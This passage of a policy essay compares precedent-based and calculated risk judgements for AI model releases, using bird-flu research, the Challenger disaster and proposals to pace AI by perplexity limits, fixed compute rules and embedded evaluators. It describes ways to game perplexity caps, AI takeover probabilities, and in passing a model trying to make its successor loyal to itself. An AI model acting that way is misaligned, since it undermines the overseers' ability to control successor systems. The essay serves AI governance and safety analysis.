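Most of the gap comes from the protections. Fouchier had a fair complaint, because his staff took precautions that many laboratories did not, and none of the infections in the US records involved flu. But multiplying the effects of several protections assumes that they fail independently. If six protections each stop nine infections in ten, multiplying their effects gives a millionfold reduction in risk. However, a worker who doesn't notice a torn glove won't take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine either. If one exposure in 1,000 gets past all six protections for a shared reason like this, together they can't reduce the risk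 by more than a factor of 1,000.

Fouchier was defending his own research, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had already called for limits on it, so each side reached the answer that suited its position. They also assessed different laboratories, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from motive. But the dispute shows that qualified people can use the same basic formula, be able to defend every step, and still reach very different answers.

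*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports that Lipsitch and his co-authors, who criticized the experiments, also wanted to judge them by their marginal benefits over safer approaches. This is reasonable, and it makes the experiments look worse. AI companies usually apply "marginal" to risk instead, which makes a release look better. Suppose a rival's model already saves 20 of the 30 lives that B's medical research would save. A company that discounts B's risk because of the rival should also subtract those 20 lives from B's benefits.

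The US government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for a study of about 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits. Gryphon mostly estimated relative risk, meaning how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than the natural one, because it thought there was too little data on laboratory accidents and human error to estimate absolute probabilities reliably. It assessed the benefits in words. This was probably honest, but it left the main disagreement unsettled, because you can't decide whether an experiment is worth doing just by knowing that it is ten times as risky as another.

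The advisory board recommended ending the funding pause once the government had a system of oversight. The health department lifted the pause in December 2017, when it had criteria for deciding which experiments to fund. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* quotes the department's definition of a potential pandemic pathogen, which uses the word "likely" four times and gives no probability. After two rival calculations and a very long study, officials went back to reviewing proposals by judgement. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish those reviews in advance so that outsiders could see the reasoning.

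### Engineers, managers and railways

People inside a single organisation can also produce very different numbers. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

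A safety official estimated the shuttle's chance of failure at about 1 in 100. He started from earlier unmanned rockets, of which about 1 in 25 had failed, and allowed for better parts and closer inspection. NASA's managers replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success had to be very close to 100%. Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 100% or that it ought to be. He suggested that they might have wanted to reassure the politicians who funded the programme, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they didn't talk to their engineers enough.

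Because the managers gave a number, we can check it against the shuttle's record. The shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. If the chance of loss on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the probability of losing at least two was about 39%. At the managers' 1 in 100,000, it was about 1 in 1.1 million. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights, since NASA later put the risk on each of the first nine at about 1 in 9.

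Feynman examined one project, but in 2002 the Danish economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, and railways cost 45% more on average. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years. A later study by Flyvbjerg's group found that new railways attracted, on average, about half the passengers that planners had predicted.

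Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes should make estimates too high about as often as too low, and that forecasters should learn from them. He concluded that project promoters were often misleading the public on purpose. That doesn't quite follow, because sincere optimism also produces one-sided errors. Selection could produce them too. If a government builds whichever project looks cheapest, it will tend to pick those whose costs were underestimated, even if every forecaster was honest.

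All three explanations might apply to AI. An executive who wants to launch B could deliberately understate the risk, or be optimistic about filters they helped design. If a company considers ten models and releases those with the lowest estimated risk, it will tend to choose the ones whose risk it has underestimated.

### Smaller than the chance of a mistake

A very low risk estimate may mainly reflect the analyst's confidence in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability that something will happen if the expert's argument is sound. The theory behind it could be wrong, or the model of the problem, or the arithmetic. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound:

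P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose testers calculate that releasing B has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 1% chance that they have made a serious mistake, and if they have, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is:

(0.0000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) = about 0.0000101, or 1 in 99,000

This total is about 100 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. If the testers did more work and lowered the calculated figure to 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. To lower the total much, they would have to become more confident that the argument is right.

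The same formula raises Fouchier's estimate considerably. If his argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the true risk in that case was at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the chance of a pandemic would be about 1 in a million per laboratory-year. That is still small, but more than 30,000 times his figure.

A false assumption can cause a serious error that checking the sums won't reveal. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release as much energy as about 6 million tonnes of TNT. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react, and the test released as much energy as 15 million tonnes.

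Ord and colleagues tested their point on estimates of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts judging such risks, and notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so a judge who hears such a figure would do better to ask how many separate arguments support the conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000.

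The correction also adds two numbers that people can choose freely: the chance that the experts are wrong, and the risk if they are. Raising the second number from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the overall risk of releasing B to about 1 in 1,000. Someone who wants to stop a project can always say that the experts might be wrong and that the result might then be terrible. They should have to name a mistake the experts could plausibly have made and explain why it would make the risk so high.

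### Changing the principle

A person can also reach a wanted answer by deciding whether the numbers matter at all. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked people whether it was permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save a larger number. Agreeing meant endorsing consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. The man had a stereotypically White American name for some participants and a stereotypically Black American name for others. Political liberals were more likely to endorse consequentialism when the man seemed to be White. More conservative participants showed no such difference.

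Conservatives did something similar in another of the five studies, about civilians killed unintentionally in a military attack. They were more willing to accept the deaths when American forces had killed Iraqis than when Iraqi forces had killed Americans. Liberals showed no significant difference here. In a further study, participants prompted to think about patriotism were more willing to accept Iraqi deaths than those prompted to think about multiculturalism.

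People did not seem to notice that they were doing this. When liberals read both versions of the first scenario, their answer to the first version they read showed the usual bias, but they then applied the same principle to the second. They apparently saw the principle as general and felt bound by it once they had stated it.

An executive could switch between principles in the same way. If the expected benefits of B are large, they may say that a responsible company has to weigh costs against benefits. If a rival's model has the same figures, they may say that nobody should gamble with people's lives. Both principles have respectable defenders, so a critic who sees only one of the decisions can't detect the switch. Uhlmann and colleagues' result suggests that an easy precaution is to have people state their rule for another company's model before they apply it to their own. But the participants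 were students and members of the public with nothing at stake, and an executive with a launch date to meet may feel less bound by consistency.

### Limiting AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a number that companies might use to limit AI progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token:

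loss = the average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would cross each limit only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders called more broadly for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

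A perplexity limit is a capability threshold and contains no probabilities or values of outcomes. But it is defined more exactly than most numbers in AI safety, so it is a good test of whether an exact definition stops people from bending a measure toward the answer they want.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own figures. But he thinks that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Companies measure perplexity, which is calculated from loss, after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to do useful work. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI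 Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

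Perplexity is also easy to make worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. An auditor would spot this at once, but a milder version might be harder to detect. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of one half, but its developer then trains it to give a probability of one in a billion for one token in every 100. Its perplexity rises from 2 to about 2.4, though it predicts the other 99% of tokens as well as before.

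Larsen and colleagues add that people may disagree about what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once. They would want competent auditors to read the training code and data. They still support the proposal, partly because a concrete metric is harder to game than a company's promise to write a viable safety case.

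Even an honest comparison is difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on how text is divided, and that OpenAI's graph might not correct for a change in that method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He reports that Toby Ord, one of the three who wrote about mistaken calculations, worries that the way the scores were measured produced the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text.

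### Checking the numbers

Those arguments about perplexity were possible because OpenAI published its figures. Within two days, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) ran their own analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They could not have done this if Pachocki had written only that progress was "accelerating significantly".

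The best defence of calculation is that it lets readers find and test the assumptions behind a verdict. If a company published its table for Model B, critics who thought the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 could put in their own number and see whether the verdict changed. They could also see that the executive had counted five years of benefits but only one year of risk. Readers of Lipsitch and Inglesby and of Fouchier can likewise see that the two sides disagree mostly about laboratory protections, and could ask for better data on those. The source of a disagreement is harder to find when the two sides argue from different analogies.

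People can also score probabilities once the outcome is known. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the company forecasts a 10% chance that attackers will get past B's filters within three months, and a critic forecasts 60%. If they do get past, the company scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the critic scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Over many forecasts, the scores show who has been too optimistic.

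Scoring forecasts of rare catastrophes directly doesn't work. If one company puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, a century of releases will probably produce no catastrophe, and both will get excellent scores. Companies would need to forecast more common events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as successful attacks on the filters, thefts of model weights or failures of monitoring. Even the shuttle managers' estimate did not look as bad as it does now until *Columbia* was lost, 17 years after Feynman's report.

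Few companies give critics this opportunity. A critic can't rerun or score phrases such as "very unlikely" in Anthropic's August report.

### Which is easier to bend?

Nobody has published an experiment in which people with the same stake in the outcome used both methods on the same AI model, so the comparison has to rely on how the methods work and on evidence from other fields.

| | Reasoning from cases | Calculation |
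|---|---|---|
| Main free choices | Which precedent, how to describe it, which differences count, what baseline | Which outcomes, whose welfare, which probabilities, what time span, which rule, when to stop revising |
| How far they can move the answer | From one real past decision to another | By any factor, as with the bird flu estimates |
| What a reader can see | The precedent and the stated reason | Every input, if the company publishes them |
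| What a reader can't see | The cases left out | The outcomes left out and the earlier versions thrown away |
| Who can check it | Anyone who knows the past cases | Anyone can redo the sums, but judging the inputs often takes specialists |

Calculation involves more free choices than reasoning from cases. The small table for Model B, with three options and two states, contains six values and a probability, and each extra state adds three more values and another probability. An executive can also change a probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million without anyone's experience contradicting it. An executive who reasons from cases has to find a real decision that looks something like B, and colleagues who remember that decision can object.

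But the choices in a published calculation are easier to find than those in an analogy. A critic can test each input separately instead of having to argue about the whole comparison at once, as critics of an analogy often do. With numbers, George Ball and McGeorge Bundy could have worked out which disagreement led them to opposite conclusions about Vietnam. They might still have disagreed, as Lipsitch and Fouchier did after finding the source of their own dispute.

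Analogies are easier than probabilities for non-specialists to judge. Pascal's readers could see that an arranged duel was still a duel, but most people can't tell whether 0.2% is a fair estimate of laboratory infections. A board member with no training in biology may find it easier to spot that B is being compared with the wrong model than to spot a bad probability. With either method, the company controls most of the evidence, including test results and misuse records, so an outsider who can follow the reasoning may still be unable to check the facts.

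How much the company publishes therefore matters more than which method it uses. If it has to publish its full working, a biased executive will probably find it easier to justify the wanted answer with a well-chosen precedent than with a calculation, because critics can rerun the calculation. If it publishes only the verdict, a private spreadsheet gives the executive more freedom to reach that answer, and citing a risk-benefit analysis also sounds more rigorous than citing a resemblance to an earlier model.

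## Can the two be combined, or is a fixed rule better than both?

A company willing to publish its reasoning can use precedents and probabilities together. Past models are a good source of starting figures, and a calculation shows how much a difference between two models matters. Precedents and probabilities can be combined in at least three workable ways, each of which can be tried on Model B with invented numbers.

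### Starting from the record

The company can begin with how often something went wrong with similar models. Suppose it finds eight general assistants, its own and its rivals', that went on sale with filters like B's. Outsiders got past the filters on two of them within a year, so the starting estimate of the chance that this will happen to B is 2 in 8, or 25%.

It then adjusts this figure for what it knows about B. Its testers attacked B's filters for three weeks and failed. In earlier tests, such attacks failed 90% of the time on filters that later held and 45% of the time on filters that later gave way. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two:

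odds that the filters give way = (1 to 3) × (0.45 ÷ 0.90) = 1 to 6, or about 14%

If someone who gets past the filters has a 2% chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack, the chance that B is dangerous is about 0.29%. This is below 0.40%, the point at which release and restriction are equally good, so the company releases B. Using the record alone, the company would have put the chance at 0.5% and restricted B.

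The decision therefore depends on how well the three-week test catches weak filters. If weak filters survived it 70% of the time instead of 45%, the chance of danger would be 0.41% and restriction would be narrowly better. A critic can see this and ask how the testers arrived at 45%. British transport planners have worked in a similar way since 2004, when the government began telling them to raise the estimated cost of a railway by 40% or more because past railways had gone over budget.

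Somebody still has to choose the eight models. If the company left out the four oldest, whose filters all held, the starting estimate would be 50% and B would stay restricted. There is also no record on which to base a starting estimate for a new kind of harm.

### Calculating the line and using cases to apply it

Alternatively, the company can calculate a threshold before any model is near it. It works out that restriction becomes the better choice at a 0.40% chance of danger, then identifies an ability that would raise the chance to that level. This might be the ability to give a novice enough help to rescue a failed experiment with a dangerous pathogen.

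No test measures that exactly, so the company compares Model B with models it has already judged. The old biology model was over the line because it told novices why an experiment had failed, and Model A was under it because it only repeated textbook advice. B explains failures as well as the biology model did, but only for some pathogens. An attacker needs only one pathogen, so the company finds that B is over the line and restricts it. Any later model that can explain failures this well for even one pathogen is also over the line, unless the company can show a relevant difference between it and B.

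Legislators and judges often divide their work this way. A statute forbids careless driving, and the courts build up examples of what is careless. An executive who wants B released can argue about what "rescue" means but can't reopen the 0.40% figure in the same meeting. But the calculation goes out of date as attackers or defences change, and the company should redo it when no release decision is pending.

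### Explaining a change of mind

The company could also decide by calculation, provided it explains any departure from its earlier decisions. US agencies have a similar duty. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that it is better than the old one.

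At a 0.1% chance of danger, release has the highest expected value for B. But suppose the company put the chance at 1% when it restricted the biology model. At 1%, releasing B scores −1 and restricting it scores 58.6, so the company has to explain why its estimate for B is ten times lower. It could point out that B's filters survived a harder attack, which outsiders can check. Or it could say that the old 1% was too high, but then it ought to reopen the decision on the biology model as well, which an executive who only wants to launch B may not want to do.

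This duty exposes a number that someone has lowered for one model, but not an overly optimistic number that the company has used every time. This combination is probably the easiest to adopt, since the company needs only its old files and someone to read them.

### The case for a fixed rule

Under all three combinations, people still judge a particular model while their company waits to sell it. Westover (2026) thinks this approach is wrong for now, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project on 30 November. Westover is criticizing a popular proposal that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and to halt development if they are unconvinced.

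Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model that could do great damage is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on "unprincipled judgements" under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Without a clear standard, auditors could also favor one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

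Westover thinks even perfect auditors would not be enough. If a company always obeyed auditors who knew whether deploying a model would directly cause harm, a thief could still steal the model, or the recipe for it, and deploy it anyway. Waiting to stop until the first dangerous model is also risky, because the company may be less able to stop than it thought. And a company that slows down now gives others a better reason to believe it than one that promises to stop later.

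As a stopgap, Westover would prefer a law that does not depend on judging each model. It might bar companies from using any AI model less than six months old, or any model made after January 2026, for AI research. It might instead cut the computing power they use for AI research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero.

None of these rules would settle whether to sell Model B. Under the six-month wait, the company could start selling B as soon as training finished, as long as it kept B out of its own research. Westover's rules address AI that speeds up its own improvement, so the company would still need some way to judge the biological risk.

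A fixed rule for that risk might be "every new model goes only to vetted users for its first three months". Nobody would have to estimate anything about B. In the first example, restriction meant that research saved five fewer lives a year, so a three-month wait would lose a little over one life. That is a small loss in B's case, but the same rule would also hold back a minor update that carries no risk.

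### How fixed limits go wrong

In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out a rule under which companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Much of the best criticism of this rule comes from the group itself, which concedes that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas time matters most later. A constant share is also poorly suited to responding to a specific discovery. If staff catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, they want to withdraw that model rather than slow everything down equally.

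A limit on the age of models is better timed, because it restricts companies more when progress is fast. Suppose companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, those models are about a fifth as capable as the newest ones, and if it doubles every two months, about a twenty-third as capable.

Companies can also get round fixed limits. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs such as computing power "seem fairly easy to game". In an example from the AI Futures Project, a company could have an outside firm generate training data with the company's models, count that as serving a customer, and take the data back. The group would ban such deals and send in auditors. But under the age limit, auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, so the rule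 would still require some of the judgement it was meant to avoid.

Better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power too. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than computing power, so any computing power outside the controls becomes steadily more useful. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a company held to 10% of its old computing power could do about as much as before after roughly two years, although the limit should also slow the research that improves algorithms. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing personally, also worries about backlash and, like Bostrom, about a sudden jump when a limit ends, but he still wants governments to build the ability to stop AI development.

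A fixed rule can also have backers who stand to gain from it. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) accepts that the leading companies may be sincere about slowing down, but notes that extra time would be strategically useful to them.

In August the AI Futures Project's ideal was not a fixed limit on inputs at all. It was a ceiling on risk, enforced by outside assessors, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month for each company. With three companies at that ceiling for 18 months, the total would be:

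1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = about 42%

The group calls this 1% threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It suggests 1% based on what seems achievable rather than what anyone would find acceptable. In its illustration, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and the United States acting alone could lower that to about 40% at best.

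Westover also accepts judgement in principle. Westover's ideal is a competent organisation that keeps deciding how much AI research is good to do, but Westover thinks companies and legislators could not agree on one. In the longer-term plans, governments should make "holistic judgements" about the pace of progress. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can be trusted to make such judgements this year. One way to respect both concerns is to treat the fixed rule as a minimum. Auditors could add to the three-month wait but never shorten it, so a company would gain less by wearing them down.

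### Protecting a method from the people who use it

Whichever method a company uses, it is harder to manipulate if the company publishes its reasons before the outcome of a decision is known. Otherwise the company can rewrite them to fit the outcome. Anthropic already publishes reasons to some extent in its Risk Reports, but the August report covered events only up to 15 July. thezvi could only guess why the company was not releasing Model 2, which might have been too dangerous or merely specialised for internal work.

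Companies also fix some thresholds in advance, but they revise them and argue about whether a model has reached them. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

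Readers know about that disagreement because Anthropic allowed outside review, which had already proved useful. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report gave inadequate evidence for its conclusion that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no", which matters because only 16 people took part. METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

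Reviewers who see only a finished report, or only a finished model, can miss a lot. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It gave the six team members equipment and desks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

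OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same level of access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project with a limited scope.

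| Evaluator and company | Team and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | An agreed set of models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
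| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from December 2026 | A handful of models and selected safety tests | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI, and OpenAI can request redactions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI's staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Transluce has some useful protections. It takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

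Giving outside reviewers deeper access can leave the public with less to check. METR wrote its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms and saw only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Once METR had employee-like access, it learned much more but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have METR's conclusions but must take much of the reasoning on trust.

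They also have to trust that METR is independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. These are good reasons to want a legal right of access, although METR showed in the November review that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public.

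Recorded dissent is rarer, and readers of a company's release decision do not normally learn whether any staff opposed it. An organisation's own decision-makers can also be unaware of dissent. The senior NASA officials who approved the last launch of *Challenger* did not know that the booster manufacturer's engineers were still objecting. A company could require every release memo to include the strongest objection in the objector's own words, and give the memo to its board and outside reviewers.

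Scoring risk forecasts after the fact has hardly begun, because so few of them include numbers. The AI Futures Project complains that even METR's report on frontier risk, published in May, gives no quantitative estimates. It would also help if one group wrote the forecasts and another acted on them, much as *Dark Speculation* proposed separating storytellers from underwriters.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

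All these protections depend on whether the person who signs the decision has understood it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, doubt that this understanding can safely be assumed. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Now people work faster, and AI can write a coherent document even if nobody at the company understands it.

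Their August proposal would make understanding a separate part of the decision, with its own evidence. The company would first write an "Understanding Basis", which explains why the safety argument is coherent, how it rests on facts, and whether it fits what outsiders know. The company would also have to list the argument's "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the purpose. For Model B, one might be the assumption that science graduates in a test can represent real attackers.

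The decision-maker then makes a "Personal Understanding Statement", claiming to understand enough to make this decision. The evidence is whether they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the company's framing of it. An assessor might ask B's executive to predict how much further novices would get if the filters failed, then compare the answer with the test results. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters.

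Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The exercise changed the company's system and its decision as well as its paperwork. The researchers also devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish people who understand from people who have only been well briefed.

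An executive who passes the test may still be biased, and their understanding may only make them better at defending the answer they wanted. In a 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people who were good with numbers were especially likely to read data on gun control in a way that suited their politics, although later attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. The test should still help prevent honest mistakes, and an executive who has put their ignorance on record will find it harder to claim surprise later.

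### What a public record would need

Companies already publish a lot about their models, but not in a form that others could use as precedent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds their claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that rival companies can copy what works, outside scientists can take part, and readers can tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones.

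To use a decision as a precedent, later decision-makers need to know the evidence, what the company decided, why, and which cases it meant the decision to cover. An entry for Model B might look like this, again with invented details.

| Part of the entry | Example for Model B | What later readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Novices finished seven of ten laboratory steps with B and four with A | Judge whether a new model is similar |
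| Options | Release, restrict, withhold, or restrict for three months and then release | See whether the company overlooked a better choice |
| Reasons on each side | "B explains failed experiments" outweighed "B speeds up medical research" | Follow this ranking or distinguish it |
| Baselines | The tools of 2021 and the best models on sale now | Notice a gradual drift toward more risk |
| Forecast | A 3% chance that someone steals B from a vetted laboratory within a year | Score it |
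| Reach | General assistants with filters no better than B's, for one year | Know when the precedent runs out |
| Dissent and redactions | One reviewer wanted to withhold B, and the company removed two test results | Judge how far to trust the entry |
| Outcome | Added after a year, including near misses | Correct the starting estimates for later models |

Stating which cases a decision covers has a precedent. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that the report's conclusions also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's review.

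The record would have to include models that companies restricted or never released. Otherwise anyone searching it would find mostly releases, and would learn nothing from a case like Model 2. Companies would also need to report some of the same tests against the same baselines, so that their entries could be compared. Somebody other than the companies should keep the record, so that a company can't quietly remove an embarrassing entry.

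Because some facts about Model B would help an attacker, the public entry could state the finding and leave the evidence with an outside evaluator, as long as the entry also listed what was missing. METR included such a list in November, in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Companies' lawyers may be a bigger obstacle. A dated entry listing probabilities and rejected precautions is the kind of evidence a court would want when applying the Hand formula after an accident. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring people who sue over a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report on it as evidence. Similar protection might persuade AI companies to write honest entries, but it would also make it harder for the victims of a careless release to prove their case.
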